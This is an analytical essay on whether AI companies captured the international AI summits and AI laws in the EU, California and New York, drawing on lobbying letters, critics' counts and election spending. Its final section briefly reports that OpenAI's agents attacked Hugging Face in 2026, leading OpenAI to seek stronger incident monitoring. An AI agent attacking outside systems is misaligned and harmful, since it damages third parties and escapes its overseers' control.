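France had plenty of reasons of its own. Its roughly 590 AI start-ups raised about €3 billion in 2022, according to DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts but limited opportunities* (2025), and Mistral alone later raised €385 million. Fortune reports that DeepSeek's model and American plans for $500 billion of AI infrastructure had "focussed minds in Europe", and that Macron's office said France must "not let this revolution pass it by". DFRLab compares the summits to the Olympic Games, which countries compete to host mainly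 for prestige.

Britain wanted a diplomatic niche in 2023, and France wanted investment in 2025. The simplest explanation for both summit agendas is that each host chose a theme to suit itself. This counts equally against the claims that companies imposed the theme of catastrophic risk at Bletchley and that of deregulation in Paris. Companies could still have had some influence, as they do over any host that wants their investment.

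### Who could take part

The organisers promoted the summit as inclusive. According to the AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, more than 700 stakeholders joined five working groups, and the organisers consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations. The steering committee also included members from outside government. The summit had over 1,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025), about ten times the number of seats at Bletchley.

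Singh and Verdier, the Indian and French officials who chaired the working group on governance, listed its members in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* as 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. The group, which met for seven months, had more civil society organisations than companies, the reverse of the Bletchley testing session.

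Joining a working group brought little influence over the result. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, judge that the committee and groups had "variable impact" and that access to the main summit was restricted. DFRLab reports that governments met behind closed doors on the second day and that the final statement came from "government-only input". If so, the companies had no formal part in drafting it either. Their executives still had more chances to talk to leaders informally, because they attended as guests and investors.

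DFRLab says civil society organisations also found it extremely difficult to get a ticket. Access Now acknowledged in *AI Action Summit* that it and some partners, particularly those from the EU, had attended the main event. But it complained that the organisers had invited few others, especially from poorer countries, and had given technology companies the platform.

Some of those organisations held an official side event on the morning of 11 February at a Paris law firm, away from the venue where the leaders met that day. Renaissance Numérique's *Global AI Governance* (2025) lists Connected by Data among the hosts. Connected by Data had helped coordinate the open letter against the Bletchley summit fifteen months earlier.

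### David Sacks's accusation against Anthropic

Vance did not name a company in Paris, but David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, later named Anthropic. In October 2025 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of increasingly capable AI systems. Sacks responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He called the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

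Amodei replied in a public statement a week later. He said harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because they were among its most important customers. He also pointed out that California's new AI safety law, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main requirements.

The exemption is a good answer to the claim about start-ups, because most of them are far below its revenue threshold. It doesn't show that the law was neutral between Anthropic and its larger competitors, some of which had less developed safety policies. The point about customers is weaker, because a company can sell to thousands of small businesses that build on its model and still benefit if few of them can train a rival model.

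Sacks's claim about responsibility was too broad. Anthropic endorsed the California bill only in September 2025, weeks before the governor signed it. American states had been considering hundreds of other AI bills, on subjects such as faked images and automated hiring. The company may have helped the California bill pass, but that does not make it the main cause of the rest. Clark's essay is also poor evidence of a strategy, since someone who was sincerely afraid could have written it.

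Sacks was not neutral, because he was a venture capitalist with ties to the start-ups he was defending, and the administration wanted Congress to override state AI laws, a step Anthropic had opposed. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 that July to remove such a measure from a budget bill. His charge also fits Yackee's finding that the losing side is more likely to allege capture. His complaint about cost could still be right, because complying with many different state laws is expensive for any company they cover. Amodei accepted this and said he would prefer a single national standard, but he didn't want to stop states from acting before Congress agreed on one.

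## Industry's place at the Delhi summit

India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, and the hosts wanted to talk about growth. Anthropic's Dario Amodei attended, four months after David Sacks accused the company of spreading fear to get favourable rules. *India's AI governance push takes center stage at summit* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Google's Sundar Pichai also attended, as did President Macron, Brazil's President Lula and the UN secretary-general. Catastrophic risk barely figured in the summit's official results, so the Delhi summit allows the complaint about the companies' access to be examined separately from the complaint about their warnings.

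### What the companies did there

The Indian government's Press Information Bureau expected more than 40 chief executives, 15 to 20 heads of government and over 50 ministers to attend. Executives had a CEO Roundtable and a prominent part in the Leaders' Plenary. Technology companies and chambers of commerce sponsored the event. Visitors could tour an AI Expo, and India used the week to promote its own start-ups.

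Much of the news was about investment. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. Two Indian conglomerates made the largest pledges, with Reliance promising $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035. If both spent at an even pace, they would invest only about $50 billion in Vaishnaw's two years, so his total depended heavily on other investors or on much faster spending.

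The frontier developers were looking for customers. Anthropic announced an office in Bengaluru and said India had become its second-largest market. OpenAI had offered Indians a ChatGPT subscription for less than $5 and later made it free for a year, according to The Decoder's *At New Delhi summit, India pushes for a global AI commons*. Some policymakers told Nolan that the summit often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering.

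### Who ran the sessions

Apar Gupta, a lawyer who founded the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, analysed who was organising the 793 events in the public programme in *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (Gupta, 2026). Government bodies, from national ministries to the IT departments of states such as Goa and Telangana, helped organise about 40% of them. Multinational companies and industry associations accounted for another 35%, which left about a quarter for everyone else.

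Gupta published his figures on 15 February, the day before the summit opened, so they describe the programme as planned. He does not explain how he classified events with several organisers, and he seems to have counted some academic institutions as government. Checking his percentages against the official programme would require sorting all 793 events again, so they are best treated as a critic's estimate.

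Even if the count is accurate, it does not show that companies dominated the programme. The Indian state was the largest organiser, and industry's 35% share of sessions is close to its one-third share of the organisations at Bletchley, although one figure counts sessions and the other counts guests. The number of sessions also does not measure influence very well, because a panel run by a state IT department counts as much as the Leaders' Plenary.

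### The complaints

Gupta's more important criticism was that chief executives had a high-level forum, while labour leaders, human rights defenders and marginalised communities had nothing comparable. He told Krishnan that this design "treats global tech companies as equals to national governments" and makes it seem normal for the companies to shape the rules directly.

The AI Now Institute had raised a similar concern a month before the summit, noting that closed talks between governments and industry had become a regular part of the summits' second day. It also argued that praising voluntary promises creates an "illusion of progress" while companies carry on as before. The institute asked whether campaigners should attend, since they might achieve more by organising nationally or against local data centres.

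The restricted day at Delhi was the fourth, 19 February, when Modi spoke to heads of state and senior executives. Hickok and colleagues report that civil society was not allowed to attend. Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, gave a similar account, which Alanoca and Okolo (2026) report in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Nelson added that the dates clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. She made these points on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had put in a distant room in the last session of the last day.

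Amnesty International complained mainly about the summit's results. According to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026), Amnesty said the summit had secured no concrete commitments to stop "destructive practices" by governments and technology companies, such as predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare systems. As at Bletchley, these are largely things that governments do.

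Alanoca and Okolo wrote that the summit faced criticism for "corporate capture", a phrase they used more loosely than Wei and colleagues do. They were most concerned about language, and what they described resembles cultural capture. Citing the journalist Karen Hao, they argued that industry had captured the meaning of words such as "regulation" and "sovereignty", so that a country could call itself sovereign while running public services on systems it cannot audit.

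Speakers at Delhi disagreed about what "sovereignty" meant, and companies may have wanted to control the term but did not succeed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told delegates that it meant "owning and using best-in-class technology", by which he meant American technology. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, said every government and hospital needed control of "the turn-on and turn-off button". Both definitions favoured the speaker's side, since Mistral sells an alternative to American models. But the most prominent advocate of the American definition was a government official, and Mozilla's *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026) observed that nobody at the summit could agree on what the word meant.

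Neither Gupta nor Alanoca and Okolo identified a clause in the summit declaration that a company had written or removed. They had good evidence that executives got access that campaigners did not, but much less evidence of how the executives used it.

### The organisers' case

India could reply that no earlier summit had let in so many people. Alanoca and Okolo give the official attendance as 600,000, hundreds of times the number in Paris. Nelson, despite her criticism, applauded India for holding the first summit in the series that was not invitation-only. The figure presumably includes many people who came mainly for the expo, so it shows how open the event was to the public but is little help in judging who influenced its results.

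The preparations are better evidence. According to the Press Information Bureau, more than 100 countries took part in seven working groups, each on one of the summit's themes. Only 28 countries attended the Bletchley summit. Hickok and colleagues credit India with expert groups, officially recognised pre-summit events and civil society sessions within the main programme. Their own side event drew over 400 people. India was also the first country in the Global South to host one of these summits, and Hickok and colleagues say it gave more weight to the Global South's concerns.

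They still concluded that wider participation did little to connect civil society to the decisions. Campaigners could speak on panels but did not help set the agenda, and the government could decide how far to include them. This criticism is fairer than saying that India shut civil society out. It also applies to most governments in the working groups if executives could speak privately to leaders on 19 February, but no public record shows what was said that day.

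Mozilla, which had signed the open letter against the Bletchley summit, was fairly positive about Delhi. It noted that "many of the top sessions are reserved for the few" but found the wider debate diverse and attendees "far less starry-eyed over big tech" than at earlier summits.

### The companies' commitments

On 19 February Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Some reports, including The Free Press Journal's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces 'New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments'* (2026), omit "Impact" from the name. TelecomLive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket. *The Big Picture India's AI Trajectory From Consensus to Capability*, from the consultancy The Asia Group,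 adds Amazon and the Canadian developer Cohere. Neither list includes xAI, Mistral or any Chinese company, though both may be incomplete.

IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) gives the titles and substance of the two commitments:

- "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage": companies will produce anonymised, aggregated information on how people use their systems, to help governments make policy on jobs, skills and productivity.
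- "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations": companies will work with governments and local organisations on datasets and tests for languages and cultures that AI developers have neglected. They keep "flexibility in the choice of tools and evaluation methodologies".

Both Delhi promises are voluntary. IANS mentions no deadline, minimum amount of data, outside check or penalty, and Hickok and colleagues say the declaration created no way to track whether anyone keeps such promises. The Seoul commitments were also voluntary, but they had a deadline and set out when a company should stop developing a model. A company could keep both Delhi promises without testing any model for dangerous capabilities.

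The usage data could still narrow the gap between what companies know and what governments know, but the commitment lets companies choose what they publish. A developer could release figures on productivity and leave out signs that its customers were replacing staff.

NeGD (2026), an Indian government agency that runs digital public services, later overstated the promise, saying companies had pledged to "ensure transparency in real-world AI applications". The companies had offered only summary statistics, but the agency's wording could suggest that a person refused a loan would be able to learn how the software had judged them.

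The promise on languages matched plans the developers already had. Before the summit, the AI Now Institute had noted that Anthropic's strategy for India included offering its technology in Indian languages, and that Google was using the country to test and improve its models. The institute asked whether attention to "linguistic diversity" would help dominant products reach more people or support local alternatives. The commitment could do both. Speakers of neglected languages benefit from a better model whoever sells it, and the Indian signatories could use shared datasets to compete with the American ones.

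Stuart Russell thought it "a good sign" that there were any commitments at all and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control more urgently than ever "in the corridors", but that none of these risks appeared in the official outcome.

The governments' own text, the New Delhi Declaration, was no stricter. It was voluntary and non-binding, and in it they endorsed wider access to AI, its use in health and education, and ethical safeguards. Nolan counted 88 countries and international organisations behind it, including the United States and China, and CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* later gave the total as 91. Nolan wrote that the declaration avoided the fact that a few countries and companies control most of the computing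 power and expertise.

### Access without talk of catastrophe

The companies were at least as prominent at Delhi as at Bletchley, but the official texts were about growth, skills and adoption. Amodei and Hassabis, who had both signed the 2023 warning about extinction, attended a summit that made no comparable statement. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies get invited by frightening governments, since a host that wants investment will invite them anyway. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that their leaders' fears automatically end up in the final text.

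The complaint about access does not depend on fear, so it applies to Delhi largely unchanged. Gupta made much the same objection to Delhi as the trade unions had made in 2023, though the mood had shifted from fear to optimism. Those who hold the corrosive version of the capture charge may even find Delhi the better example, since talk of opportunity gives governments less reason to regulate than talk of disaster does.

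Mozilla's account offers some support for this. It describes opposition to regulation as a "blanket mantra" at the summit, used against competition policy as well as AI rules. Speakers cited the European Union's AI Act as a warning, often inaccurately, and Mozilla suspected a public relations effort by those with a financial interest in avoiding rules. It did not name them or show that they had coordinated.

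Delhi gives less support to the entry-barrier version of the charge. Mozilla says that open-source AI was attacked as a security risk at Bletchley, but that it found "undeniable recognition" of open source's importance at Delhi. Mozilla campaigns for open source and may exaggerate the change. Still, if closed developers hoped to use their prominence against open-weight rivals, neither the declaration nor the commitments gave them any advantage.

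The result would probably not have been stricter without the companies. India's AI guidelines, released before the summit, advised regulators to "avoid compliance-heavy regimes", and Kratsios rejected centralised international oversight in his speech. Because the host and the most powerful participant both opposed heavy regulation, a binding text had almost no chance, whoever attended the CEO Roundtable. Companies may have influenced both governments at home before the summit, but that claim would need separate evidence.

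Present harms got more attention at Delhi than at Bletchley, as discussion moved away from catastrophic risk. Mozilla says that safety discussions dealt with bias, online safety, language and jobs instead of human extinction. The shift did not produce rules on these harms, and Amnesty complains that no enforceable duties followed.

### Plans for Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs. The government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the work.

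The Swiss government has also set a rule that sponsors' contributions "will not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes". This directly addresses one of the suspicions about Delhi. Outsiders could check compliance only if the organisers published who paid, how much and what they received in return. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* reported the rule as a ban on "undue influence", which is weaker because it allows some influence and someone must decide how much is acceptable.

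Companies and civil society are both expected to take part. In *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, promises a series of consultations called Road to Geneva, open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. Officials were already collecting opinions in April 2026, when two Swiss ambassadors helped moderate an invitation-only roundtable in Zurich. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* combined the roundtable's results with 55 written submissions. BAKOM also wants to involve international bodies based in Geneva, including the Red Cross and the International Labour Organisation, according to Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*. Worker representatives help govern the labour organisation, so it could bring in the unions that had no place at Bletchley.

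Open consultations do not determine who can join the leaders' sessions, and access to those sessions was the main complaint about Delhi. Hickok and colleagues want "mingled tracks" in which governments, companies and civil society deliberate together. They also point out that the summits have no permanent secretariat, so each host can change the arrangements. Alanoca and Okolo want campaigners to help design the agenda, and they call for financial support for people who cannot afford to visit Geneva, one of the world's most expensive cities. The Geneva summit could easily be more orderly than Delhi's but less open to poorer countries.

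Industry also has an organised role at the Geneva summit. The association digitalswitzerland, which promotes Switzerland's digital economy, calls itself an "official partner" and plans a large side event, according to its *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*.

In July 2026, Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible, called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). At digitalswitzerland's annual forum in September, he said the summit should produce a joint declaration, which governments would develop further in the United Arab Emirates in 2028, according to Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026). Beyond a human rights treaty Switzerland had already signed, he wanted companies to set their own guidelines and standards for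 trustworthy AI. He said too much regulation could keep firms away from Switzerland.

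## What the companies did when binding rules were proposed

Companies were free to break any promise they made at the AI summits, but they would have to obey a bill that became law. They therefore usually write to legislators to say which clauses they want to keep and which they want to remove. These letters can help test both versions of the capture charge. Under one version, we would expect companies to defend costly duties, and under the other, we would expect them to try to remove those duties.

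### OpenAI and the European AI Act

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it reserved the strictest duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and education. Legislators later considered treating general-purpose models as high-risk too, since customers can use them for almost anything. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes OpenAI's response, based on records TIME obtained from the Commission. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022, and in September the company sent a seven-page paper arguing that, by itself, "GPT-3 is not a high-risk system."

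OpenAI made several specific requests, and the text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 met at least three of them:

- OpenAI did not want general-purpose models to count as high-risk by default. Parliament dropped the wording that suggested they should and gave their developers a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments.
- It wanted to scrap an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work. The amendment did not appear in Parliament's text.
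- It wanted exceptions for minor uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions. Legislators added an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions, which Daniel Leufer of Access Now said "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

Altman's request for a licensing agency eight months later was compatible with this, since it mainly concerned future models. But OpenAI had asked for lighter duties on the products it was already selling, as we would expect if the corrosive version of the charge were true.

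It is less clear whether OpenAI caused Parliament's changes, since Microsoft and Google had made much the same argument. OpenAI says it commented at the request of policymakers. There is also a respectable case for regulating uses instead of models, since one model can write poems or sort job applications and only the second use is risky. But, as Perrigo notes, the duties then fall on the companies that apply a model, which are often smaller than the one that built it.

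The final Act, adopted in 2024, still requires providers of general-purpose models to document them. Providers of the models that pose the greatest risks must also test them, secure them and report incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, one of the world's largest technology companies, refused to sign but must still obey the Act. Mistral signed although it had lobbied for lighter rules in 2023 and is the kind of new entrant that strict rules are supposed to keep out.

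### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety protocols and test whether a model could help cause mass casualties or a major cyberattack. Early versions would also have created a state agency to issue guidance and allowed California to sue developers who didn't meet the requirements, even if nobody had been harmed. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), no other California AI bill that year drew as much disdain from large technology companies, start-up founders and investors.

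OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener, arguing that national security was a matter for the federal government and that companies might leave California. It also listed steps the federal government had already taken, including signing the Bletchley and Seoul declarations and obtaining voluntary commitments from developers. The letter is good evidence that a summit text can help a company argue against a law, but not that the argument persuaded anyone. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI mainly objected to who would regulate rather than to what the bill required.

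Anthropic used the Seoul summit to make the opposite argument. In a July letter to legislators, Anthropic (2024) cited the promises companies had made there and said that its own safety framework had been a reasonable burden. But it refused to support the bill without large changes. It wanted California to drop the proposed agency, remove most enforcement that would apply before harm occurred, and let companies decide what their safety protocols contained. In exchange, it accepted that a developer should share liability if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe.

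Anthropic got part of what it wanted in August, when legislators removed the agency and narrowed the state's power to act before any harm, though they moved some of the agency's functions to another office. Anthropic (2024) then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was about halfway between the original and its own version, and that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain of this.

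SB 1047 was the closest thing to Altman's licensing proposal that any American legislature seriously considered, and OpenAI, Google and Meta argued against it. That is hard to explain if they wanted strict rules as a barrier to entry. Anthropic's requests also mostly spared small firms. For example, it proposed that a company modifying someone else's model should be covered only if it spent at least $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater.

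One of Anthropic's requests looks more self-interested than the others. It wanted to delete the bill's section on uniform pricing for computing power and AI models because the section had nothing to do with catastrophe. That was a fair point about the bill's purpose. But Anthropic sells access to its models, and uniform prices might have protected small customers from getting worse terms than large ones. Yandle would have examined this sort of clause, although one clause is not enough to establish a motive.

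The more credible entry-barrier objection concerned open-weight models. Meta complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", as the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reports, and argued that developers would stop releasing models if they could be liable for what other people did with them. Start-ups would then lose a cheap source of technology even if the bill never applied to them directly. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) also warned of harm to the open-source community, although they supported the aim of responsible development. Other opponents said that SB 1047 favoured closed developers by requiring developers to be able to shut a model down. If so, OpenAI and Google opposed a bill that would have given them an advantage.

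Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be equally dangerous, and that it did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting (Newsom, 2024). The first objection should alarm anyone worried about barriers to entry, because meeting it would require regulating smaller companies.

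The companies tried to influence the decision, and they got the result they wanted. But Newsom had other reasons to veto the bill. Nancy Pelosi and other Californian members of Congress had asked him to, as had some prominent scientists and open-source groups. He also mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which gives any governor a reason to be careful with the industry. The veto is therefore a plausible case of corrosive capture, but only if the bill would have served the public. Hinton and Bengio thought it would, while Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had worked at Google, opposed the bill.

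### SB 53 and its successors

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of academics and industry experts to advise him, and Senator Scott Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53. Wiener's office said it would turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law and create a "level playing field". Opposition was much weaker this time. The Senate passed the bill by 37 votes to none, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

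OpenAI did not support it before then. In a letter to Newsom that August, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) proposed on the company's behalf that California treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the European code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already committed to both. Under this plan, a voluntary agreement with Washington could have replaced a duty under Californian law, so OpenAI came close to requesting the corrosive outcome in writing.

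In the same letter, however, OpenAI asked California to exempt small developers from rules that larger companies could more easily comply with. A company that wanted compliance costs to drive out start-ups would not normally ask for this. The final law did not adopt OpenAI's main proposal, though it allows the state to accept a comparable federal rule on incident reports in place of its own.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. Anthropic (2025) said it would prefer a federal law but that AI would not "wait for consensus in Washington". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that he liked the distinction between large and small companies because Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition".

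The law resembles what Anthropic had proposed for SB 1047 a year earlier, with one large omission:

| Anthropic's proposal, July 2024 | SB 53, as signed in September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety protocol, with the content left to the company | Publish a safety framework, with the content largely left to the company |
| Penalties for failing to publish, or for false statements | Civil penalties, which the attorney general can seek |
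| 15 days to report a safety incident, instead of 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| No new agency to set standards | Incident reports go to an existing emergency office |
| Shared liability if a poor protocol contributes to a catastrophe | No such rule |

The missing liability rule was the part of Anthropic's plan that could have cost developers the most. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic warned that transparency alone might let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and risk little except public disapproval. It later endorsed SB 53, which relies mainly on transparency. According to Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53*, legislators had also removed a requirement for outside audits from the bill in September 2025.

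This does not show that Anthropic wrote the law or wanted the omissions. Newsom's advisers had recommended transparency too, and Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53* reports that Anthropic still wanted more detailed testing requirements. But over two years, the bill moved towards what developers found tolerable, and each step removed one of their duties. Although SB 53 is a retreat from SB 1047, it is an advance on the previous law in California, which required no safety framework at all, so any capture was weak in Moss and Carpenter's sense.

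New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's SB 53. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fines from $30 million to $3 million, but developers must still report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois passed its own version, SB 315, in 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI backed the New York and Illinois laws, and that both have stronger requirements than California's.

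### Do the rules fall on small entrants?

The entry-barrier version makes a prediction that anyone can check, since each rule has a threshold below which its strictest duties do not apply.

| Rule | Who has the strictest duties | What a small company faces |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models presumed to pose systemic risk, because training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | The same duties, if it trains a model that large |
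| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost over $100 million to train; for modified versions, a cost of $10 million or more | Nothing directly, unless it spends that much |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Lighter duties, if it trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | No duty to publish a safety framework |

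None of these rules imposes its strictest duties on a start-up that builds products on someone else's model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt even a start-up that trains a very large model from those duties until its revenue passes the threshold. The evidence is therefore strongly against the claim that American frontier laws are a barrier to small firms.

The European rule is more exposed to the objection because it has no minimum revenue. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a fixed threshold will cover more models as technology advances, and eventually smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Suppose training costs $1 million for every 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so that a model at the European threshold costs $10 million. If the price halved every two years, the same model would cost $2.5 million after four years, which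 many start-ups could afford. The Commission can raise the threshold to prevent this, but the threshold does not rise automatically.

SB 1047 avoided the problem by combining a computing power threshold with a cost threshold. As computing became cheaper, a model of a given size would have fallen below $100 million and the law would no longer have covered it. Ball prefers to regulate companies instead of models, which the revenue thresholds in California and New York partly do.

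Thresholds don't remove every burden on small firms. Meta's argument that start-ups depend on open models still applies, and a company approaching $500 million in revenue has to prepare for duties it doesn't yet have. Legislators can also lower a threshold later, once a system of inspection exists. These concerns are reasons to watch the laws, but they are much weaker than the 2023 charge that safety rules would leave AI to a handful of companies.

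### The bill that Britain did not introduce

Britain, which started the summits, has no comparable law. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans, repeated the aim in weaker terms. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that legislation would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding, but two years later there was still no bill.

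Without a bill, companies had no clauses to support or oppose in public, so their positions cannot be compared as they can in California. A critic may see the absence of a bill as the most complete form of corrosive capture, but the claim is hard to prove because a firm that stops a bill before publication leaves little evidence. Press reports in early 2025 attributed the delay to ministers' wish to stay close to the Trump administration, and a dispute over copyright then made any AI bill harder to pass. Ministers also wanted investment. To establish capture, a critic would need to show that companies asked for the delay and that ministers would otherwise have gone ahead.

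### Pre-emption and election money

American companies could also avoid state laws through pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. OpenAI (2025) complained that some 1,000 state bills could create a "patchwork" and wanted clear national standards.

Pre-emption would merely save companies paperwork if Congress replaced the state laws with equally strict national duties, but it would leave them with self-regulation if Congress passed nothing. In its letter on SB 1047, Anthropic said it feared that Congress would not act in time, and two years later Congress had still not passed a frontier safety law. In December 2025, after the Senate had voted down a ban on state AI laws, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

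The dispute then moved into the 2026 congressional elections. Two networks of super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates, spent a combined total of more than $110 million. Pre-emption was one of their main disagreements, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
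|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter rules on AI |
| Main backers | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife; the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic and other supporters of AI safety |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own figures |
| Candidates for Congress elected | 41 of 48, with two further races undecided | 10 of 17 |

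The totals and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future had more money than it spent. It says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 alone, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). The Brockmans gave it $25 million, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the total political contributions of Andreessen and Horowitz at $116 million and those of the Brockmans at $50 million, mostly to Republicans.

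The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost it in June after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. OpenAI had backed the act, but money from its president, Greg Brockman, helped defeat Bores. Brockman donated personally, so his donations do not prove that OpenAI's support was insincere. Still, a legislator deciding whether to write a similar bill would probably give more weight to the $8 million spent against Bores than to OpenAI's statement of support.

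Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, thinks the spending was meant to "intimidate" legislators into avoiding the subject. If she is right, the number of winning candidates is a poor measure of its success, because the benefit would come from bills that legislators never introduce. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had helped to "elevate the issue of AI".

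Leading the Future's high success rate also reflects its choice of candidates, many of whom had safe seats. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's analysis, reports that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. In one such race, for the Senate in South Carolina, the network and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican, who lost. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI committees lost. Wiener won with Public First's help, as did Manny Rutinel, who had worked on a Colorado AI law.

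Both networks took money from people who profit from AI, so the industry's money did not all support one outcome. A firm that invests in start-ups and the president of OpenAI funded the same campaign against regulation. This also fits the entry-barrier version badly, since on that theory start-up investors should oppose the established developers. Anthropic was on the other side, and announced a $20 million donation to Public First in February 2026. Its donation is consistent with sincere concern, and also with the wish to burden its rivals that David Sacks had alleged.

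The Intercept reported that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, a practice that a watchdog group said broke disclosure rules. HR NEWS notes that supporters of stricter rules also have a transparency problem.

### OpenAI asks for more regulation

In August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The attack had fallen outside the law's reporting rules. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, before release, and to improve security throughout development. It was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law, according to The Next Web.

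*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems. He objected that the new duties could create a "moat" around established companies, because smaller developers would struggle to pay for the staff and technology required. OpenAI itself argued in 2025 that large firms could absorb such costs but early-stage teams often could not. Kimura also said the protections might still be necessary.

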